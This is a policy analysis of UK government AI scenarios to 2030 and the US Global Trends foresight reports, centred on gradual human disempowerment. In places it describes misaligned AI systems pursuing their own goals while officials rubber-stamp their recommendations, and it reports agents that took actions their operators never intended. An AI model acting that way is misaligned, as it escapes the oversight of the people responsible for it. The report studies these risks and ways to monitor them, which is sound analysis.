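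GO-Science gives few figures for these economies. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to quantify three paths for the United States to 2030. The paper comes from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, and Anton Korinek was also one of the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. In the model's modest case, unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points and AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the economy grows by 15 per cent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers has no job.

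In that extreme case, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The economy would have to be a third larger for workers as a group to earn what they earned before, which would take little more than two years at 15 per cent annual growth. A treasury could then collect as much income tax as before, despite the fall in labour's share. Transformation Economy lacks the growth needed to offset a smaller share. It describes a country that buys AI from abroad, so a model of the American economy is a poor guide to it.

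### Gradual changes in the narratives

AI companions appear in the mildest of the five scenarios, Slow Burn, and the most extreme, Take-Off. In Slow Burn, many young people depend on them for friendship, therapy and romance, and are less motivated to form relationships with people. Slow Burn has the lowest adoption score, but that score mostly reflects how businesses use AI. In Take-Off, many young people prefer companions to human friends, and social trust weakens. GO-Science explains in an annex that companies tune these systems to satisfy the user, so someone who relies on them for a long time may get less practice at tolerance, empathy and settling quarrels.

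The three scenarios in between do not mention companions. GO-Science warns that a point made in one scenario may apply to all of them, but a team that tests its youth policy only against Augmented Growth would have to remember to consider companions.

Loss of skill appears most clearly in Augmented Growth, the favourable future. Many workers' cognitive skills atrophy, which causes particular concern in high-stakes industries, and many workers cannot do their jobs properly when the AI fails. Workers and employers have little reason to reduce their reliance on AI, because wages are rising and making staff practise without it would lower output. In Transformation Economy, skills are lost between generations. Firms still want experienced experts but stop hiring beginners, so nobody can replace the experts as they leave the workforce.

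The passages closest to gradual disempowerment are about how decisions get made. In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say on high-level strategy and supervise teams of agents, but they overrule the agents less and less, "gradually eroding human influence over decision-making". Because the systems in this scenario generally do what their operators want, it comes closer than anything in the first set to a future in which AI works as intended and people still lose influence. In Take-Off, people with the formal power to approve decisions almost always rubber-stamp recommendations they struggle to understand, which gives a misaligned system more room to pursue its own goals.

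GO-Science leaves open whose influence erodes in Transformation Economy. If the agents follow their operators' intentions, a company's owners may keep their influence while its middle managers lose theirs. GO-Science does not say whether ministers, judges or council officers also stop overruling the machines. Elections evidently still matter somewhat, since populist parties campaign against AI, but it does not say whether those parties can change anything.

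GO-Science asks officials to work out what they would need to monitor to see which future is arriving. Departments could measure how often people overrule AI, which would be a good indicator, though an ambiguous one. If staff in a benefits office rejected 8% of AI recommendations in 2028 and 1% in 2030, the system might have improved, or the staff might have stopped checking. The office could find out by adding some cases with known mistakes and counting how many the staff catch.

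In Transformation Economy, profits also gradually leave the country. British banks and professional firms pay American companies for AI, and businesses pay for cloud computing in continental Europe because expensive energy and planning rules keep data centres scarce at home. Income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises. By contrast, GO-Science's first set of scenarios listed higher tax revenues among the opportunities of a very similar future.

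A government in that position might try to tax the foreign suppliers, but the scenario makes this difficult. The country needs their systems for productivity and defence, access to the best ones depends partly on alliances, and trade imbalances have weakened Britain's negotiating position. The state relies less on its citizens' wages and more on companies it does not control. In the first set of scenarios, states' dependence on technology companies was a wildcard. GO-Science has now moved much of it into a main scenario, but it considers the strain on the budget without examining how the change affects what voters can still demand.

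In the outlook to 2040, displaced workers eventually find jobs in care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, and the economy divides into a small group of owners and highly productive professionals and a majority in insecure work. Robots may take over much physical labour by 2040. GO-Science suggests that the country could then need a new social contract, because under the present one people receive resources in exchange for their work. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument, but they also say that people have power partly because their work is needed.

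GO-Science makes its most direct statement about gradual change last, writing that even if AI systems stay secure, "humans will likely become increasingly disempowered" as they hand over more key decisions. The sentence closes a paragraph about sudden breakthroughs and security risks, so an official who skimmed the paragraph headings would miss it.

### More secure systems, fewer people

GO-Science describes how each uncertainty may change along with the others. In its account of security and jobs, organisations are likely to give secure systems more access and autonomy. Because these systems need less supervision, employers then need fewer people. For example, a council that trusts its planning software to approve loft conversions without review no longer needs officers to check those decisions.

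Good safety research can therefore speed up displacement, and officials responsible for safe AI may add to the work of those responsible for employment. This link is plausible, but security is only one of several influences on jobs. The five scenarios mostly show the opposite pattern, so an official who looked only at the table might conclude that security protects jobs. Take-Off has the least secure systems and the highest displacement, because its AI is very capable and an arms race pushes everyone to use it anyway. Augmented Growth has the most secure systems and a displacement score of only 2. Only Transformation Economy fits the link, with a 4 on both axes.

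The annex also lists three ways in which people might lose control of AI. They might give it up gradually by outsourcing more and more decisions, misaligned systems might deliberately cause harm, or systems that run critical infrastructure might malfunction. GO-Science discusses all three under security, which suits the second and third much better than the first. The top of the security axis describes systems that act as intended and stay within human control. A country that slowly handed its decisions to software that worked as intended could score 4 or 5 there for years. No single axis covers this problem, so an official has to read the security score together with the adoption and displacement scores to notice it.

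### Limits of the design

GO-Science calls its approach "techno-political" and states that none of the six uncertainties focuses explicitly on AI's effects on society. It covers those effects in the sections on adoption and jobs and suggests that departments develop them further, naming job satisfaction, loneliness, inequality and education among the gaps. It also acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. But trust has no axis of its own, so no two scenarios differ mainly in how far people trust AI or one another.

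Like the first set, the scenarios are "policy off", but GO-Science does not follow this rule strictly. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes allies, including the UK, agree on safety standards. The rule limits the scenarios more in their treatment of public opposition. In its economic assumptions, GO-Science specifies that no regulation, redistribution or public backlash has stopped the spread of AI in any scenario.

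Transformation Economy therefore has mass protests that change nothing. That is a sensible starting point for testing a policy, but weak evidence about whether a democracy would correct itself. Jedlička's criticism about missing feedback applies to this scenario, but less to Slow Burn, where public hostility makes organisations cautious and some choose to keep AI out of their services.

GO-Science did not estimate how likely each scenario is. This is normal practice, and it stops readers from planning only for the scenario rated most likely. It also lets a busy department set aside an inconvenient scenario without having to dispute a probability.

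The scenarios' timing is the most serious problem for readers interested in gradual change. The largest changes in the workforce come suddenly, from 2029. Within about two years, companies in Transformation Economy automate most remote work, beginners stop finding jobs, tax receipts fall and people lose the habit of overruling machines. That is fast for organisations that had barely started using AI. By GO-Science's own figures, only about one in four British firms used it in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms did. The scenarios don't date the intermediate steps, such as law firms first halving their trainee intake, so officials cannot tell how much warning they would get.

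The evidence available in early 2026 did not settle how quickly AI would displace workers. In January, the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) concluded that the available research did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy.

### The slow scenarios after the autumn of 2026

In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 supports scientists but remains limited at producing new insights. GO-Science writes that systems at this end of the capability axis "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". It published that statement in June 2026, and by October the statement was no longer true for mathematics.

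On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). That day it also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently find answers even slightly better than the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist who had spent years on the problem, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

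Ten days later, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), one of the company's internal models found, with no human input, the core of an unexpectedly fast method for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. In November both companies released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

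A defender of the slow scenarios could reply that mathematics is a special case. Computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to find them, and GO-Science warns in its annex that gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to tasks such as designing experiments. The model also made progress on fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given, based on the total of about 4,000 that Zvi Mowshowitz gave in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). And finding a proof is no evidence that AI can negotiate or set an organisation's goals, both of which remain human strengths in Slow Burn.

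The reply is now weaker when applied to experiments. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI models on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models chose the experiments, and a fixed coding agent ran them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt among 24 human experts.

Even GO-Science's middle path looks cautious in places. The METR figures that GO-Science cites imply that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every three months up to February 2026. GO-Science's annex uses an older estimate of about seven months across many domains. Even at that slower pace, task length would grow from 12 hours to a working month by the spring of 2028, yet the path that GO-Science calls a continuation of current trends has AI completing tasks of "a month or longer" only by 2030. METR's measure covers well-structured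 software work, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the economy. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the AI minister, reported that the length of cyber security tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

Much of Slow Burn still holds if officials rewrite its account of AI capability. In the scenario, adoption is low because of legal liability, public hostility and organisations that are slow to change, and a model that proves theorems does not remove those obstacles. The incidents Narayan described in the same statement might even strengthen them. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents working for hours or days with little supervision took consequential actions that their operators never intended.

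None of the scenarios combines very capable AI with slow adoption. GO-Science generally assumed that better AI leads to more use, but conceded in its list of limitations that capability and use could diverge. The omission is important for gradual change because a country that adopted very capable AI slowly would have time for slow processes to run their course, and might also have time to notice them. A hospital, for example, might hand over one task this year and another the next.

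### Use by departments and in Parliament

Thirteen government bodies took part in the scenario workshops, including the Treasury, the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence and the departments for education and health. GO-Science's list does not include the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs unemployment benefits and job centres, although displacement was the new uncertainty. GO-Science based the new scenarios on desk research, expert workshops and peer review, and it describes no public discussions like those it commissioned for the first set.

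The best-documented use of the scenarios is by the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted them to test its own strategies. It assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how the health system would deploy it, govern it and get value from it. The department then reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for its own field. For example, it took adoption to be partly about whether the health service builds up its own capability or gets locked into a supplier's platform, and cooperation to be about whether the UK builds or buys its AI.

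The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It examined their effects on health care, social care, patients, staff and fairness. It also interviewed people including clinicians, regulators, academics and AI companies. Analysts coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and used them to revise the scenarios.

Given the autumn's results, the department's decision to assume high capability looks sound. But in making that assumption, it dropped the two scenarios in which public attitudes keep AI out of parts of health care, and those attitudes could persist however good the systems become. The department also left labour displacement off its list of reinterpreted uncertainties, although it examined the effect on staff. That makes it harder to compare a hospital that uses AI to help its radiographers with one that uses it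 to replace them. The published case study describes how the department carried out the exercise, but not what it found or whether any policy changed.

The scenarios seem to have been little known in Parliament. In a February 2026 debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Labour Market Changes*, the minister said that the government was planning for all possible outcomes. A member of the House of Lords who follows the subject then worried that the government did not appear to have tested a future in which AI destroys jobs much faster than it creates them. The first set of scenarios, public since the previous April, already contained such a future in AI Disrupts the Workforce.

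There is little evidence that the scenarios have been used since June 2026. Global Government Forum covered them in July but reported only the uses that GO-Science intends. In October an MP asked about the basis for a government claim that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Narayan replied that the figure came from a 2023 report commissioned by Google, and gave a newer official estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion. He called the estimates hugely uncertain and did not mention the scenarios.

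That range is entirely positive, but in Transformation Economy, lost wages and departing profits cancel nearly all the gain, and GO-Science describes growth as lower overall. A Treasury official who relied on the range alone would not plan for that case. The scenarios should help prevent such oversights.

A package of AI measures that the Chancellor announced on 24 October is closer to the scenarios' concerns. According to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the package's aims include helping home-grown AI firms to expand, which would keep more of the profits in the country. But ministers already had that aim long before June, so the similarity is not evidence that the scenarios influenced the package.

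The clearest continuation of the work is in economic modelling. GO-Science wrote that the Future of Work Unit and a forthcoming institute would examine some of the uncertainties about automation, productivity and growth. That institute, the AI Economics Institute, has absorbed the unit, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*. It plans to develop models and scenarios that connect technological paths to economic outcomes, and to study how AI affects the division of income between workers and owners of capital and the concentration of profits among firms. If the institute publishes dated estimates of wages and tax receipts under each path, departments will have part of the timeline that the 2026 narratives lack.

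## The United States Global Trends reports and their end in 2025

The best-known American foresight series, Global Trends, covered the whole world and looked much further ahead than the British scenarios, which are about AI and stop at 2030. The National Intelligence Council published seven editions between 1997 and 2021, about one every four years, each looking some 15 to 20 years ahead. The council is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. The council timed each edition for the start of a presidential term, when officials would be drafting a new national security strategy.

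The last edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), came out about a year and a half before ChatGPT. AI is only one of its subjects, alongside ageing, climate change, debt and the rivalry with China. It is still useful for studying gradual change because the council organised the whole report around slow forces. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence closed the group that wrote it and dropped the next edition, which was already in draft.

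### How the council built the report

The council's Strategic Futures Group arranged the report in three layers. The first covers structural forces in demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The group chose these four because they affect almost every country and existing data allow reasonably confident projections. For example, it expected the world's population to grow by about 1.4 billion, to 9.2 billion, by 2040.

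The second layer, which the group called emerging dynamics, covers how people respond to those forces within societies, within states and between states. These responses are less certain because they depend on human choices. The third layer consists of five scenarios for 2040.

Ageing shows how the layers connect. In the first layer, populations in Europe and East Asia grow older and begin to shrink, which slows economic growth. In the second, governments have less to spend while citizens demand more. In one scenario, the cost of caring for old people then crowds out spending on schools and research. In another, ageing countries recruit guest workers.

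The group spoke with high school students in Washington, civil society organisations in Africa, business leaders in Asia and environmental groups in South America, among others, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* to the report. The foreword says these conversations challenged the group's assumptions, but gives no example of one that changed. The State Department's intelligence bureau also hosted dozens of workshops and exchanges with outside experts, according to the National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements*.

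### The five scenarios

The group built its scenarios by asking how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. The council did not publish a grid of answers, but the narratives imply roughly the following.

| Scenario | Global challenges | Relations between states | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Worsen step by step | Democracies cooperate under American leadership | Innovation and better public services |
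| A World Adrift | Worsen step by step | Major powers ignore shared rules | Emergency relief and short-term stimulus |
| Competitive Coexistence | Worsen step by step | The United States and China trade and compete | Economic growth |
| Separate Silos | Severe break | Countries retreat into rival blocs | Self-sufficiency and defence |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | Severe break | The EU and China lead a broad coalition | Climate, food and poverty |

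In Renaissance of Democracies, the success of the COVID-19 vaccines leads democracies to coordinate their research in AI, biotechnology and other fields. A decade of breakthroughs brings an economic boom. Governments use the added revenue to improve services and fight corruption, and public trust recovers. China and Russia fall behind as repression drives away their scientists.

In A World Adrift, many economies never fully recover from the pandemic. Protests spread, but the opposition movements cannot agree on what they want. China becomes the world's largest economy by 2030 and by 2035 has forced Taiwan into talks on unification, but it does not want to run the world.

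In the Competitive Coexistence scenario, the United States and China restore trade because neither can prosper without the other. They still compete over technology and political influence. Large corporations manage much of the flow of goods and information. Prosperity makes leaders complacent, and they postpone hard decisions about the climate.

In the Separate Silos scenario, trade disputes, job losses and cross-border threats lead countries to put up barriers. Most of the world lives behind national internet firewalls by 2040. Governments increase surveillance and mix elements of democracy with authoritarian rule to keep order at home.

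Tragedy and Mobilization starts with a famine in the early 2030s, after fisheries collapse and harvests fail. Unrest brings down governments. In Philadelphia, rumours on social media about bread shortages set off three days of violence that kills thousands of people. A global coalition then brings in sweeping reforms.

Two of these scenarios show how slow and sudden harm can lead to different political responses. In A World Adrift, crises emerge "gradually and sporadically over the decade", and the council thought this would limit political support for anything beyond emergency relief. In Tragedy and Mobilization, a famine strikes within a few years and leads to reforms that the slower crises did not produce.

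*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that slow problems leave time to respond. In the A World Adrift scenario, citizens have plenty of time, but too few of them ever agree on what to do with it. The scenario gives officials a specific assumption to test, though it is not evidence that politics works this way. If a ministry expects to act once the public demands action, it should ask what event would prompt that demand.

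The council also described the path to each future more fully than GO-Science did. Every scenario has a short, dated history headed "How we got there". Some dates mark single events, such as a 2031 G7 meeting that endorses freer trade, but the dates for slow changes are rougher. In A World Adrift, for example, the squeeze on spending for schools and research has set in by the late 2020s. The council did not date the steps that led to the squeeze, so an official cannot tell when a government could still have protected those budgets.

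### AI as one technology among several

The National Intelligence Council's *Technology* chapter covers AI alongside new materials, biotechnology, space and networks of connected devices. The council expected AI to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, through better health care, safer transport and personalised education. It mentioned artificial general intelligence only in a definition, as something a future system might achieve.

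The council wrote that AI would transform almost all industries, creating some kinds of jobs and eliminating others. It expected many future jobs to involve teams of people and machines. Its remedy for unemployment was education and retraining, which help only if there are enough jobs to retrain for. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, written five years later, companies automate most remote work by about 2030, and displaced workers would often be retraining for jobs that were also about to disappear.

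The passages on surveillance are much starker. The council thought privacy and anonymity "may effectively disappear by choice or government mandate" as networks tracked people at work and at home. Authoritarian governments would probably use the data to monitor and even control their populations. Cameras already common in public places would feed AI systems that follow people and vehicles across cities. This would make some crimes rarer, but new crimes and perhaps new forms of discrimination would appear.

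The council treated delegating decisions to AI as an ethical problem. It warned that opaque systems could be biased or produce unexpected outcomes, and it recommended cooperation on transparent and trustworthy AI. The passage does not discuss what happens to the people who used to make the decisions. For example, even if a lending system were fair, transparent and accurate, a bank that relied on it for fifteen years might have nobody left who could judge a loan without it.

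In the National Intelligence Council's account, AI and related software affect society most strongly through information. Its *Societal* chapter predicted that algorithms and social media platforms would produce content that could overtake expertise in shaping politics and society. Power would pass to whoever generates content and whoever decides who sees it. People would be unable to check everything themselves, so they would rely on gatekeepers they already trusted, usually from their own group. Corrections would have little effect, because a belief tied to someone's identity also gives them belonging and status.

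That argument has held up well. It was an account of machine-made content as a source of influence from before large language models made such content cheap to produce, and it included a step-by-step explanation of why fact-checking would not solve the problem. By comparison, the council's account of jobs is a list of likely effects with no mechanism connecting them.

None of the three questions behind the scenarios is about AI, and technological progress in them largely depends on politics. Democracies make breakthroughs when they cooperate, and innovation declines when countries withdraw into blocs, although advances in AI help some of the blocs cope. GO-Science's scenario sets instead treat AI capability as one of the main factors that shape society. An official with only the American report could study how a trade war might slow AI, but would struggle to study how a sudden advance in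 AI might change a country's politics.

The scenarios also assume that human labour stays valuable. In Competitive Coexistence, several rich, ageing countries bring in guest workers to fill service jobs, which they would be unlikely to do if machines could staff care homes and restaurants cheaply. Separate Silos does include decades of job losses in some countries, but attributes them to globalisation. Among gradual changes, *Global Trends 2040* treats ageing and climate change as drivers and labour displacement by AI as a side effect.

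### What people expect and what governments deliver

The main gradual change the council described was a widening gap between what people want from their governments and what governments can provide. The council expected this gap to raise tensions, threaten democracy and perhaps eventually lead to new ways of governing.

Part of the evidence comes from opinion surveys by the communications firm Edelman. In 2012, trust in institutions was 5 percentage points higher among the "informed public", meaning graduates with high incomes who follow the news closely, than among everyone else. In Edelman's 2021 report, the difference was 16 points. In 16 developed countries, the share of the wider public that trusted government never rose above 45 per cent after 2012. The council thought AI could reduce trust further as people struggled to tell what was real.

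Here the council explained well how one change leads to another. Slower growth disappoints people who expected steady improvement. They lose trust in national institutions and turn to groups of people like themselves. These groups make conflicting demands that no government can meet, which lowers trust further. Renaissance of Democracies shows the reverse process, in which growth pays for better services, which restore trust. The council therefore did include some of the corrective feedback that Jedlička looks for.

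However, the council expected people to become more powerful, nearly the opposite of what Kulveit and colleagues expect. It argued that education, city life and mobile phones were giving people everywhere more means to press their demands. China's middle class, for instance, grew from about 3 per cent of the population in 2000 to 52 per cent in 2018. The council worried that governments would be too weak to meet these demands.

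Both accounts could be correct, because they measure different things. Phones make protests easier to organise, but whether a protest achieves anything depends partly on what the government would lose by ignoring it. A government that needs few workers, soldiers or taxpayers would lose less. A foresight team that counted protests would conclude that citizens were gaining power, even if the protests were achieving less each year.

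The difference is clearest in the council's treatment of public money. It wrote that countries able to raise productivity with AI could deliver more services, cut their debts and help pay for their ageing populations. By the council's reasoning, this is good news because it narrows the gap between what people demand and what governments deliver. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, it is also dangerous if the money comes from a few AI companies instead of from wages, because the state then depends less on its citizens. The report has no scenario in which services improve while citizens lose influence over the government.

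The report's material on surveillance comes closest to describing AI that works as intended while people lose influence. A camera network that helps a regime silence its critics does what its operator wants, but in that case a ruler takes influence away deliberately, and the victims know who did it. The council did not develop the case in which a democracy loses control through thousands of decisions to delegate to AI for convenience.

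The 2012 edition, which looked ahead to 2030, had already discussed robots that could remove the need for human labour in some factories. The 2017 edition, the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends Paradox of Progress*, set out to illustrate "deep, slow-moving shifts" as well as sudden breaks. It warned that automation and AI might change industries faster than economies could adjust, displacing workers and closing off the usual route by which poor countries develop. This was a stronger warning about jobs than the one in the 2021 technology chapter.

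### How accurate the reports were

The early editions missed some large events. The Washington Times (2012) reviewed them when the fifth edition came out. The 1997 edition, which looked ahead to 2010, did not predict the financial crisis of 2008, or the Asian one that began later in 1997. It predicted that North Korea would be transformed and that military tension on the peninsula would end. The edition released in January 2001, eight months before the 11 September attacks, mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor an attack on American soil. It also expected the world economy to return to the growth rates of the 1960s.

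Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the series that year in a *Foreign Policy* article, which the University of Pennsylvania lists as "Trending Upward". In an extract in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), they doubted that anyone could forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. Some of the council's successes were also hard to credit. It correctly predicted that Saddam Hussein would no longer rule Iraq by 2010, but its prediction of a world with several centres of power by 2025 was too general to easily call wrong.

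Tetlock based his pessimism on about 28,000 predictions that he had collected from 284 experts over 20 years. He found them only slightly more accurate than chance, and accuracy dropped noticeably beyond one year. Experts who said they were 80 or 90 per cent sure were often right only 60 or 70 per cent of the time. Horowitz told The Washington Times that the most common fault in reports like Global Trends was to treat the conventional wisdom of the day as a guide to the distant future.

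The two researchers wanted the council to attach explicit, testable probabilities to possible futures. Forecasters usually score such probabilities by squaring the difference between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25, so a useful analyst has to average below 0.25 over many questions.

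A 20-year forecast takes 20 years to score, but forecasters can make slow change easier to track by also forecasting the intermediate steps. The council could have given a probability that Edelman's trust gap would exceed 20 points by 2025, and another that more than a given share of tax officials' decisions would be automated by 2030. Readers could then have scored these forecasts within a few years and seen early which slow processes were moving faster than expected.

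American intelligence agencies have been reluctant to use prediction markets or polls of forecasters systematically, even for short-term forecasts. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals to find out why. They called the reluctance surprising because these methods often produce more accurate predictions than traditional analysis.

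The usual defence of scenarios is that they are not forecasts and should not be scored as forecasts. The council wrote that its scenarios were not predictions and that it wanted "to widen the aperture as to the possibilities". A ministry that plans for a famine that never comes can still learn from the exercise that it has no food reserves. The council's five scenarios also contradict one another by design, so it would be odd to mark it down for getting four of them wrong.

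This defence applies much better to the third layer of *Global Trends 2040* than to the first two. The chapters on structural forces and emerging dynamics contain many plain forecasts, with words such as "likely" and "almost certainly", and it is fair to ask how often they prove right. Most of the misses that The Washington Times listed were forecasts of this kind.

The council's misses were mostly about events. An edition could overlook 11 September and still be right about ageing, so this record is weak evidence of how well the council forecast slow change. The most instructive miss here is its 1997 judgement that the erosion of the Russian central government's authority would "not be easily reversed". Vladimir Putin rebuilt that authority within a few years. Writers who call the loss of human influence to AI irreversible are making a similar judgement about a process at an earlier stage.

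Some forecasts that sounded fanciful did well. The Washington Times opened its 2012 article by poking fun at the council's forecast of self-driving cars by 2030. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

### Whether anyone used them

Gale (2021) reports in *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report* that Avril Haines, the incoming director of national intelligence, reviewed Global Trends 2040 before it went to President Biden and Congress. He found its public release much more muted than the plans he had described in 2015, when the council was preparing to unveil an edition at the South by Southwest festival in Texas.

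There is much less evidence that the reports changed a decision. According to the foreword, the report is meant to give officials a framework while they write a national security strategy. Biden's strategy of October 2022 paired competition between major powers with shared challenges such as climate change and disease, as *Global Trends 2040* had. But many people in Washington were thinking in those terms by 2021, and the council had consulted some of them, so the report may have shaped their thinking or reflected it.

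Better evidence that Global Trends was used would be a passage in a strategy that an official could trace to a particular scenario, or a plan that a department rewrote after testing it against one. Such evidence is harder to find because the council did not set out policy options for departments to test, and it does not seem to have asked them to report back. The British health department's adaptation of the 2026 scenarios is better documented than any comparable use of Global Trends.

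### The closure in August 2025

On 20 August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a reorganisation that would cut her office by more than 40 per cent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. The press release, ODNI (2025), accused the intelligence agencies of leaks and of using intelligence as a political weapon. ODNI's accompanying *Fact Sheet* listed the Strategic Futures Group among the units to close.

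The office gave two reasons. It accused the group of neglecting its purpose and of letting what the office called the "deep state" use it to push a partisan agenda. It also said that Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft 2025 edition and found that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda "counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

The second accusation does not prove the first. Analysts break professional standards when they hide doubts, ignore contrary evidence or recommend a policy. Finding that a president's priorities will lead to trouble breaks no standard if the evidence supports it. The office has not published the draft, quoted from it or named a standard that it broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether the complaint was fair.

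SAN's *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* reported that Jake Sullivan, who had been Biden's national security adviser, quickly denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda. Former officials told The New York Times that another motive may have been that the material on climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels.

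Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, wrote the fullest rebuttal, *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, in The National Interest. He argued that the reports are further removed from current policy debates than almost anything else the agencies produce, because they look so far ahead and describe problems without proposing solutions. He also credited earlier editions with identifying the possibility of a global pandemic and of more migration. But the council admitted in 2021 that it had lacked a full picture of how disruptive a pandemic could be.

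The critics have a good case about the published editions, but Gabbard rejected an unpublished one. Distance from current policy also protects the reports less than Pillar suggests. A report that treats climate change as one of four forces shaping the world has implications for energy policy even if it recommends nothing. A report that made labour displacement a main driver would likewise have policy implications for a government counting on AI for growth. Foresight about slow change will often conflict with somebody's present plans, and a unit that reports to a political appointee has little protection when it does.

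As part of the reorganisation, Gabbard also told IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might not prove relevant. IARPA had funded Tetlock and Horowitz's work on measuring and improving forecasts. The office was closing its long-range unit for poor analysis, and Gabbard was directing IARPA away from the sort of research that might have improved that analysis.

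Restarting the series would take time. SAN pointed out that staff spend months under one administration preparing an edition that appears early in the next administration. A new team would have to rebuild contacts and collect the data again. On the old timetable, the next chance to publish is early 2029.

### AI in the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment

The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly list of threats, which they must give to Congress by law. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) describes the latest, dated March 2026, as an assessment of the most direct and serious threats to the United States, "primarily during the next year".

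The agencies call AI a defining technology of the century. Their discussion of it is about a page long and mostly covers competition. China wants to replace the United States as the global leader in AI by 2030, and both countries want to design and make advanced chips at home. In recent wars, AI has influenced the choice of targets and sped up decisions. The agencies expect it to help design weapons, attack computer networks and sort intelligence.

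The section on AI also contains one sentence about human control, which calls it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" but does not explain how people might lose that control. A later passage recommends careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before the armed forces and intelligence agencies deploy such systems widely. Careful engineering can address the risk of a drone selecting the wrong target, but it would not help if officers at a headquarters stopped questioning the software's recommendations because they were usually right. The section does not cover jobs, public trust or dependence on AI companies.

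Agencies that work mainly on foreign threats can't fairly be expected to say much about American jobs. They can also handle slow processes when an adversary is behind them. For example, the same assessment projects that the number of missiles able to threaten the United States will grow from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. But a list arranged around hostile states, gangs and terrorist groups has no natural place for slow change that nobody intends, such as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural risks. The council had written in 2021 that many shared challenges lack "a direct human agent or perpetrator" but would still test national security.

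Climate change is one subject that US threat assessments have dropped. The 2019 assessment, from Donald Trump's first term, gave it a full paragraph. The 2025 assessment left it out, as Axios reported in *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025), and so did the 2026 assessment. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, found only traces of the subject. The agencies mention that extreme weather drives migration and that the Arctic is becoming more accessible, but they don't name climate change as a cause.

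The effects of AI on society could appear in the same way. Suppose that over ten years a friendly government comes to rely on one foreign company's AI for its tax and benefits systems. The yearly list might accurately report a cyber attack on the company one year and a dispute over its prices in another, without ever describing the dependence that made both serious.

A yearly report can repeat a measurement more often than a study that appears every four years. The 2026 assessment does this for deaths from synthetic opioids and for migrant encounters at the southern border, which fell 79 per cent from 2024 to 2025. The agencies could also measure foreign governments' reliance on Chinese and American AI each year, and after five years the results would be better evidence of gradual change than most scenarios offer. Someone would first have to decide that the subject was worth measuring, and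 long-range studies like Global Trends were one way to find such subjects.

Sikorsky also quoted an article she had written with Josh Busby and Greg Pollack after the closure. They warned that destroying the government's ability to analyse future trends, including those in AI, puts national security at risk and gives influence to competitors. They added that China has not stopped planning for the long term.

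### Changes at the office since the closure

The office that closed the series lost its director, Tulsi Gabbard, in May, as Defense Priorities' *Tulsi Gabbard Takes the Exit Ramp* (2026) reported. President Trump appointed Bill Pulte as acting director. According to O'Neill's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* (2026), the choice suggested a more political role for the office. On 28 July, Pulte announced a 30 per cent cut in staff, hours before a vote on Jay Clayton, the nominee for permanent director (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

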